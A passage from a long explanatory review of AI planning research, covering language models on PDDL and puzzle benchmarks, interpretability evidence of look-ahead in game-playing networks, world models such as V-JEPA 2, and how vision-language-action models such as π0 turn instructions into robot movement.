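This ability is also very recent. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 solved 20, and none when the names were scrambled. GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 205 with the original names and 152 with scrambled ones. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement probably comes from training GPT-5 on problems that require reasoning.

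### Recognising a domain under scrambled names

When the words in the tasks were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. All three therefore got some help from the meaning of the words, though Gemini, the best of them, got rather little. Its reasoning text also became much longer on scrambled tasks and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

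In its reasoning text, Gemini 3.1 Pro often named the puzzle that the random strings disguised. For instance, it identified Sokoban from the way one object pushes another around a grid. It consistently named Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so it may have used strategies remembered from training on those four, but it never named Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

Scrambling lowered Gemini's score by seven tasks both in the four domains it never identified by name (from 141 to 134) and in the four it did (from 104 to 97). If recognition were keeping the scrambled score up, the score should have fallen further in the unrecognised domains. These figures therefore don't support the retrieval explanation, but they don't rule it out, because a model could perhaps use a remembered strategy without writing down the puzzle's name.

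### Computing cost and shortest plans

A classical planner runs on one processor core and solves some of these tasks within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the language model uses orders of magnitude more energy and time. If a problem is already written in PDDL, there is little reason to use a language model instead of a classical planner.

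The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch. This always works but can waste many moves when much of the tower is already right. Finding the shortest plan is a harder problem, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports by contrast that the plans of Google's own Gemini 3 Pro matched the shortest possible length with "near-perfect precision" on problems where LAMA gave longer plans or none. In one series of tests, the model had to dig out and stack between 4 and 220 goal blocks, and it found a shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100.

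The details are less flattering. In that series the model produced a valid plan for about 58% of the problems, and a shortest plan for only 21%. The classical planners had 60 seconds per problem, against the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed. The problems also had a special structure, with never more than one goal block in a tower. Each block in the way then costs two actions and each goal block above the lowest costs two more, so the shortest length is

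2 × (blocks in the way) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1).

Clearing each tower and then stacking is enough to achieve this length. The model had to keep careful track of a long list, but it didn't have to weigh one goal against another. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, the model found valid plans just as often, but it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have had a good method for the easy arrangement but lacked an equally good one for the harder arrangement.

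### A steeper fall on smaller problems

In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues published apparently contrary evidence. They renamed a growing share of the vocabulary in 40 Blocksworld problems without changing the shortest plans.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. The problems had two to eight blocks and needed at most ten steps. The model could write at most 2,048 tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached a limit 32 times as high. The decline was 11 problems, from 27 solved to 16, and the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap slightly.

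In a separate test of four open-weight models, the same Qwen model solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of renamed ones, though one would expect the renamed ones to be harder. Debnath and colleagues say they can't explain this. They also say they lacked the resources to test the leading closed models, and they make no claim about them.

The experiment is still useful because it changes only the words. Its result also fits that of Corrêa and colleagues. Renaming reduced Qwen's successes by 41%, the same proportion as DeepSeek-R1's. Dependence on familiar words seems to be a real weakness of language models, though it has shrunk in the best of them. A reader who saw only the headline figures might mistake a result about a two-year-old model for one about current models.

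### Corridors and sliding tiles

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box between them. The player only has to push the box in one direction until it reaches the target. The study tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, in four orientations. Accuracy fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed in long corridors.

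Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to miscounting the squares, and a small chance of error per square adds up over a long corridor. It would be odd to call this a failure to plan, since the task involves no decisions. The scoring was also strict, since a plan one push short counted as a failure. Some other language models do better. On corridors of 90 to 100 squares, GPT-5-mini had scored about 13%, while La Malfa and colleagues measured 34% for GPT-5 and 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model older than both.

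The 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame, does require choices. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random puzzles and no tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 8% when given only the rules and 30% when the prompt demonstrated a search method. Its total rose to 68% when the researchers then let it continue from its last legal position up to three more times, told it what had gone wrong and gave it the length of the shortest solution. On average, each solved puzzle took 24 minutes and used 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough.

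In a final experiment, models had to choose one move at a time from a list of legal moves. This should have made the task easier, but no model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt.

The test's design partly explains that zero. Each request showed the model only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so between requests it lost any plan it had formed and any record of earlier positions. A competent solver would still have succeeded by working out a full solution each time and playing the first move, but the models evidently didn't do this. A controller that asks a language model for one action at a time, with no memory between requests, could get stuck in loops in the same way.

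### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known argument that reasoning models can't plan, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

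Every model did well on puzzles up to some size, then scored almost zero on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and failed from about eight. Near the size where they failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude made around 100 correct moves in one large Hanoi puzzle, but went wrong after about four in a river crossing that takes 11 to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that worked examples of larger river crossings are rare on the web, which would fit the retrieval view.

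Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written largely by the language model Claude Opus. It pointed out that the river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple's test had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions run into output limits, and that some models stopped on purpose, stating in their output that this was to avoid making the answer too long. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models got it right in under 5,000 tokens.

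The objection about the river crossing is correct. The one about output length is weaker, as Lawsen's own correction shows. An early version assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step. Without that assumption, a move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Asking for a program is also a weak test, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. It does show that a model can give a user a complete solution that it can't reliably write out move by move.

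Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the problem of length, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue began to struggle at four. On solvable river crossings, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hard cases were small ones with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that models never ran out of tokens on Hanoi puzzles of up to eight disks.

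Apple's paper was therefore wrong about the river crossing but right that the models of early 2025 made mistakes in long Tower of Hanoi solutions. Its broader conclusion, that such models may face a fundamental barrier, has not held up well. GPT-5, released two months after the paper, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift in tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

### Results on newer models

Few planning studies keep up with model releases. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, from October 2026, still uses GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The available results for newer models are mixed.

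*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 96%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 30%, while the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 4%. Settings mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with reasoning switched off and 92 with a low reasoning setting. A low score without reasoning is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do.

*MindTopo* (September 2026) uses puzzles involving things such as mazes, pipes and knots, and includes both questions about a situation and planning tasks that require a sequence of moves. Every model tested on the full set did worse at planning than at answering questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best averages, with 60% on the questions and 50% on the planning tasks. On the easy level, it scored 82% in planning, while people scored almost 100%.

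The contrast with the competition tasks is striking because GPT-6 Astra is much newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. One likely reason is that a PDDL problem lists every relevant fact as a separate line of text, whereas a knot or a maze first has to be turned into such facts. Factory work usually has to be turned into such facts too.

### Pairing a model with a checker or planner

The studies above mostly make the language model work alone, which is useful for studying the model but makes little sense in practical use. Anyone who only wanted an 8-puzzle solved would have the model write a search program. Schepanowski and Ling did not let the model use code because that would have hidden the ability they wanted to measure.

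Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in 2024. In this system, a language model suggests a plan, a checker tests it and returns any errors, and the model tries again until the checker accepts a plan or the attempts run out. If a model had a 30% chance of finding a valid plan on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would find at least one in five attempts 83% of the time. In practice, models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Monti and colleagues cite a success rate on Sokoban of 10% to 12% for OpenAI's o1-preview alone and about 43% for an LLM-Modulo system, which used much more computation.

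Another arrangement is to have the language model write the PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. La Malfa and colleagues built a system that does this and calls the language model again to repair the PDDL after an error. With it, GPT-5.4 went from 7% to 100% on the deceptively renamed deliveries, and from 33% to 100% on Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been close to 100% on its own, did not improve. On the long Sokoban corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 78% to 20% when it used the system.

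Models differ widely in their ability to write correct PDDL. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote descriptions that led to executable plans for 90% of its test problems. Llama 4 Scout wrote valid syntax in fewer than 7% of cases, and often repeated the same failed correction until it ran out of attempts.

Kambhampati can fairly say that the classical planner did the planning in these systems. They test the model's description of the problem instead, because a planner or checker can only guarantee that a plan is right for the problem as described. Monti and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a planner for the Sokoban corridors, along with rules that experts had written and checked, so the model only had to describe each corridor. It made seven syntax errors in 320 runs. Most of the failures came from well-formed descriptions that gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner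 correctly solved a different puzzle from the one set.

The same thing could easily happen with the pump housings. If the description leaves out that two mills share one clamping fixture, a planner may put a housing in each mill at the same time, and VAL will accept the plan. A worker would then discover the mistake when looking for a second fixture.

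## Do AI systems predict the results of actions before acting?

Some AI systems predict the results of actions before acting, most clearly in games. Robots can also plan with learned predictions, but usually only a short way ahead, and they can fail when an object's shape changes. The PDDL problems above came with a complete list of what each action does. Nobody can write such a list for pushing an oily casting across a table, so a system that plans physical work needs its own world model to predict what its actions will do.

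### Planning with a model

Planning with a model means comparing actions by their predicted results before taking any of them. The procedure is the same whether the world model is a set of chess rules, an engineer's simulation or a trained network:

1. Observe the current state, and stop if it matches the goal.
2. Propose several sequences of actions.
3. Use the world model to predict the state that each sequence would lead to.
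4. Score each predicted state by its distance from the goal.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
6. Return to step 1.

Suppose a robot arm has to slide a casting 10 cm into a fixture, and its planner compares pushes of 5, 8 and 12 cm. The table is oily, so the world model predicts that the casting will slide 2 cm further than the arm pushes it, to 7, 10 or 14 cm. The arm makes the 8 cm push, but the casting hits a dry patch and stops at 9 cm. The camera shows that the casting is 1 cm short, and the planner works out the next push from that position.

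Feedback control alone would also correct the last centimetre, but it couldn't rule out the 12 cm push before the casting hit the back of the fixture. A learned policy might choose an 8 cm push directly from the camera image if its training included enough oily tables. From the outside, that would look exactly like planning, so some researchers have looked for predictions inside the networks.

### Decoding information and altering it

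Researchers usually test for such predictions with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input and tries to predict something from it, such as a later move. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, though the task requires no planning.

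To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. In Pearl's terms, this is an intervention rather than an observation.

### Stored routes in a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban. Each level has four boxes to push onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, without a built-in world model or search program.

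For every square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. A second probe made the same kind of prediction for the player's own steps. Both were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the board. The predicted directions usually joined into connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends, and some changed course after meeting an obstacle. When the player had to wait five turns before its first move, the decoded routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

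The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. When they made this change in the network's last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of levels, and in a separate set it pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar strength, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. Making the change in the first layer instead gave a lower box result of 56.2%, still well above the random figure.

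*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) describes part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned world model. Obstacles produce negative values that spread backwards along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge.

This is strong evidence against the view that trained networks can only match patterns. But the network plays a single game with fixed rules, and Bush and colleagues do not settle whether a general agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

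### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network evaluates a position in one pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not.

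Each puzzle's best line of play includes at least the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. A probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy. To test whether that move affected the network's choice of first move, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activity for one square into its run on the original position. Copying the activity for the square where the player's second move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Every other square had less than a third of that effect on the logarithm of the odds, except the altered square and the square where the first move would land.

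They also found a single number that controls how much information passes from the second move's landing square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this one to zero was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.

The researchers deliberately chose hard puzzles and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines together, but both depended heavily on the position. Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. A production controller with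 the same fault could predict that cutting at full speed will break the drill, yet still cut at full speed.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writing a poem has to anticipate only its own text, which is easier than predicting what an opponent will do or how a casting will turn out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the next line with "rabbit". Jacopin (2026) describes the experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?* and tries to extend it to other models.

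The Anthropic researchers broke the network's activity down into features, recurring patterns that each correspond roughly to a word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed both and injected a feature for "green". This changed the line's final word only when they did it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

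Hanna and Ameisen say a language model is planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a particular word later and also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. They tested the open Qwen-3 models, which have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion adjustable weights. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest usually wrote "an", and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely.

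Couplets were harder. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The models had settled on a sound in advance, but the words they wrote before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words did.

Jacopin found even less evidence of planning in four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), had reported a successful replication. According to a correction added in July 2026, the position that affected the rhyme in those experiments was the last token before it. A model that improvised would also choose its word at that position.

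Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the finding applies. That seems right, since experiments on such small models can't refute a claim about a much larger one. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because the company hasn't released Claude's weights.

### GPT-6 Astra in games without instructions

Outsiders mostly have to judge the strongest models by their behaviour. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to try the controls to learn what they do, infer the goal and then reach it. Memorised plans should not help much, and people can solve all the games.

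ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the best score was 99.9%, for about $19,000, and the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none. GPT-5-Thinking had kept returning to earlier positions in the 8-puzzle when it lost its memory between moves, so a lack of memory may explain much of what looks like an inability to plan.

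With preserved reasoning and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by those who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. A system that pressed buttons until something worked would need many more actions than a person, so this is good evidence that Astra learned the rules and used them to choose its moves.

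Astra's notes also support this. They use a compact notation that Astra invented for the objects, their positions and the effects of the controls. The entry "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" records a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another entry records the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faces and that the player is carrying nothing.

Reading a system's notes provides weaker evidence than altering its internal activity, as researchers did with the Sokoban network. But in a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, which made its predictions explicit. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and then wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This code carries out most of the planning procedure listed earlier, and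 anyone can inspect it. The human players had no such tools, so the test can't be used to compare Astra with them.

### How far a game resembles a workshop

Like a technician learning to use an unfamiliar machine without a manual, a player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to find out what each control does, keep track of the current state and plan a series of actions. Astra's result is therefore relevant to setting up equipment and diagnosing faults, at least where software can operate the controls.

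Machining metal differs from playing these games in several ways. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. An action that worked once in a game will work again in the same state, but in the pump shop the same push moves one casting 10 cm and the next one 9 cm, and the cutter is slightly blunter after each housing. A mill also keeps cutting while a controller works out its next command, whereas a turn-based game doesn't change between moves. A player can safely try every control in a game, but doing that on a running mill could break the spindle.

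A world model for such work has to account for friction, weight and partial information. Astra used symbolic rules, but it is hard to see how anyone could write such rules for the feel of an oily casting. The main alternative is to train a model on video and recorded movements to predict the results of actions.

### Planning robot movements with V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned mostly from video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid parts of the picture in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict what was missing. As LeCun had proposed, the network predicts an abstract description of each hidden part instead of its pixels.

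They then trained a second network on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's recorded movements. This network takes a description of the current image and a proposed movement, and predicts the description of the next image. The combined system is called V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for "action-conditioned".

To set the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. Let *z* be the description of the current image, *s* the arm's current position and *g* the description of the photograph. The planner looks for movements *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ that minimise

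|*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ; *s*, *z*) − *g*|,

where *P* is the description that the network predicts after those movements. The planner starts with random candidates, keeps the best, generates new ones near them and repeats. In the reported tests it compared 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. This took 16 seconds for a single movement of at most about 13 cm. The arm then moved, the camera took a new image and the planner started again.

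Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model from 2024 that outputs movements without predicting their results.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
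| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts. Picking up and placing a box requires grasping it, so it is odd that the longer task succeeded more often than grasping alone.

Human help may be part of the reason. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also fixed the number of movements for each stage. The planner looked only one movement ahead, so people did the long-range planning and the system found the movements from one photograph to the next. Even so, the 18 movements took nearly five minutes to compute.

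Assran and colleagues write that looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up when the network uses one prediction as the input for the next, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, avoids the wait to compare candidate actions at each step by using its world model during training. Dreamer trains a policy on predicted outcomes, and the policy then acts immediately. In 2022, a version of Dreamer learned to make a four-legged robot walk after about an hour of real-world practice. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy in a similar way to give V-JEPA 2-AC's planner a better starting point. Policies trained this way have the same weakness as other stored plans.

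### Successors in 2026

Newer systems need fewer hints. In *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), researchers gave a real robot arm only one photograph of the goal. Models of every size had some success on each of three tasks, and larger models generally did better. π0.5, a vision-language-action model used for comparison, picked and placed an object in 53% of attempts but never lifted one in a separate task. The researchers still had to prepare the goal photograph by moving the robot through a programmed motion and placing the object by hand.

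Better scoring of possible actions also helps. *D-JEPA* (September 2026) aims to make a world model's predictions more useful for choosing between actions. On two tasks with a physical arm, it raised the success rate from 64% to 81% with the same planner as V-JEPA 2-AC. *Slot-JEPA* (October 2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1% on a set of arm-planning tasks, compared with 35.2% for the newer V-JEPA 2.1.

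Scores on simple simulated tasks are even higher. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% on PushT, in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into position. That figure is a poor guide to performance in less familiar conditions. In tests on *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a test platform released in May, success rates fell sharply for most models after even mild changes in appearance.

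Image features learned beforehand from large collections of pictures can remedy some of this fragility. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (August 2026) compared models on PushT after changes to colours, backgrounds and shapes, and the models that used such features performed much better when the appearance changed. But every model failed when the shape of the object changed, because a new shape makes contact in a different way. This failure matters more for the pump shop than the headline scores do, because customers can order parts with new shapes. The shop has more control over appearance, since it can standardise its lighting and paint its fixtures one colour.

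A planner also has to allow for outcomes it can't undo. Many of these models predict only one future, which may leave out a small chance of disaster. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (November 2026) proposes generating several possible futures for each plan. In its example, an agent considers crossing a frozen surface and falls through in some of the predicted futures. The equivalent in the pump shop is a fast cut that usually saves a minute but occasionally ruins the casting.

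### LeCun's case for trained world models

Dina (2026) reported in July, in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that LeCun, who co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper while at Meta, considers large language models a dead end. He also argues that a planner should predict abstract descriptions instead of pixels, and that physical work requires a trained world model. Results from V-JEPA 2 and its successors are relevant to both claims.

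The best early support for abstract prediction came from a comparison with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip company Nvidia. Assran and colleagues, who developed V-JEPA 2, adapted Cosmos to the same robot data and planned with it. Each movement took four minutes to compute, even with a tenth as many candidate movements as with V-JEPA 2, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task. The comparison isn't quite neutral, since they adapted Cosmos themselves and reported that nobody had used it to control a robot before. But the difference in speed is too large for tuning alone to explain.

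Evidence also suggests that prediction can improve a policy. On four tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark, D-JEPA raised the average success rate of vision-language-action models from 61.7% to 76.8%. Some developers have combined prediction and a policy in robot controllers called world action models.

It is much less clear that a separately trained world model is necessary. π0.5 placed objects in about half its attempts without one. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and planned with them, which is close to what LeCun says language models can't do. He could correctly reply that these games contain no friction, weight or contact. But the trained world models also fail to handle contact once the shape of an object changes, so they haven't yet shown the advantage he expects where a workshop would need it most.

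## How do learned systems turn an instruction into robot movement?

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each small movement, which is too slow for most factory work. Faster systems usually split the job between two networks. A large, slow planner breaks the instruction into steps and checks whether each step worked. A faster network, the motor policy, turns the current step into joint movements, usually without comparing alternatives. Such a robot therefore does most of its planning in words and produces its movements through something closer to pattern recognition.

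### One instruction from camera to motor

Suppose a worker in the pump shop tells a robot arm to "put the part in the tray", and the part is a bearing cover lying on the bench. The planner receives the sentence and a camera image and writes two steps, "pick up the bearing cover" and "place it in the tray". It passes the first step as text to the motor policy, which combines it with new camera images and the arm's current joint angles. The motor policy then outputs a chunk, a series of closely spaced target positions for every joint. Conventional controllers, much like those in the CNC mill, drive the joints to those targets. Meanwhile, the planner keeps checking the video and sends the second step once the cover is in the gripper. If the cover has slipped out, the planner sends the first step again.

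The table shows typical rates. The figures for the motor policy and its chunks come from π0, a model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in October 2024.

| Stage | Input | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Instruction, camera video | "Pick up the bearing cover" | Once per step, every few seconds |
| Motor policy | Images, joint angles, current step | 50 target positions, covering one second | Twice a second |
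| Chunk playback | The chunk | The next target position | 50 times a second |
| Joint controller | Target and measured angle | Motor torque | About 1,000 times a second |
| Current loop | Required and measured current | Voltage to the motor | 16,000 times a second in a fast drive |

π0 carries out 25 of the 50 targets in each chunk, which takes half a second, before it takes in new images. During that time the joint controllers still hold the arm on its path, but the robot doesn't respond if the cover slides away. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres in that half second. π0 could react sooner, because it computes a chunk in less than a tenth of a second on a desktop graphics card. But switching chunks frequently can make an arm jerk, because two successive chunks may begin different movements that are equally good.

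Other systems run their networks at different rates. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, the large network runs seven to nine times a second and the small one 200 times.

### From SayCan to π0

Google's SayCan (2022) was an early system of this kind. Its robot had a library of trained skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second network used the camera image to estimate how likely the skill was to succeed. The system multiplied the two scores, and the robot ran the skill with the highest result. If someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight, picking up the sponge might score 0.5 for usefulness but only 0.1 for likelihood of success, a product of 0.05. Finding the sponge might score 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for it first.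 On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time.

Code as Policies, also from Google in 2022, had a language model write a short program instead. The program called ready-made functions for locating objects and moving the arm, and it could use loops and arithmetic, for example to place six covers 5 centimetres apart. The robot could still do only what those functions allowed. DeepMind continued this approach alongside its motor policies. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes Gemini 2.0 controlling robots through generated code, or from a few examples in the prompt, without training on robot movements.

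RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2023, represents robot movements as text. The researchers divided each component of a movement, such as forward travel or wrist rotation, into 256 intervals, and trained a vision and language model to write the interval numbers. The robot could then use what the model had learned from the web, for example to move a drink can to a photograph of a named singer. In unfamiliar settings it succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 32% for its predecessor. But the largest version produced only one to three movements a second. The researchers also reported that web data had given the robot no new physical skills, although it could apply movements it already knew to new objects.

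π0 kept the pretrained vision and language model and added a smaller network that outputs smooth movements in chunks. Its successor π0.5, from April 2025, does both jobs in one model, first writing the next step as text and then producing the movements for it. The division of labour therefore doesn't always need two separate models.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

π0 is easier to explain than most commercial systems because Physical Intelligence has published its design and weights. Its main part is a vision and language model with about 3 billion weights. The added network, called the action expert, has about 300 million.

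The model cuts each camera image into 256 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the words of the instruction and the joint angles into lists of numbers. The action expert can use all of these lists when it computes a movement, and training determines how much each one counts. If the instruction mentions a bearing cover, the patches that show the cover should strongly influence where the gripper goes.

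The training data come mostly from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of such recordings, from seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks. Each example pairs the camera images and joint readings from one moment with the operator's next 50 movements. Because robots have different numbers of joints, π0 always outputs 18 numbers per movement, and simpler robots use only some of them. After this general training, developers usually fine-tune the model on careful demonstrations of one task. The broader, messier data are still useful because careful demonstrations contain few mistakes, and therefore few examples of recovering from them.

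A network learns these movements poorly if it is trained only to minimise its average squared error. Suppose a post stands between the gripper and the tray, and operators went left around it half the time and right the other half. The path with the lowest error is the average of the two routes, which runs straight into the post. π0 avoids this with *flow matching*, a method that turns random numbers into one plausible chunk.

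Let *o* stand for the images, words and joint angles, and *A* for the chunk that the operator demonstrated. The training procedure draws a chunk of random numbers ε and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two chunks:

*X* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε.

The network receives *X*, *o* and τ and outputs a direction *v*. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

|*v*(*X*, *o*, τ) − (*A* − ε)|²,

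where *A* − ε is the direction that leads straight from the random chunk to the demonstrated one.

For example, if one number in the chunk is 0.8 in the operator's movement, the random number is −0.4 and τ is 0.25, then *X* is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following it for the remaining 0.75 of the way adds 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 to *X*, which gives 0.8, the operator's movement.

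When the robot is working there is no demonstrated chunk, so π0 starts from random numbers and follows its own directions in ten steps:

*X* ← *X* + 0.1 × *v*(*X*, *o*, τ), with τ rising from 0 to 1.

At first the direction may point between the two routes around the post. As the chunk begins to resemble one route, the later steps move it the rest of the way to that route. The large model processes the images only once, while the small action expert runs ten times.

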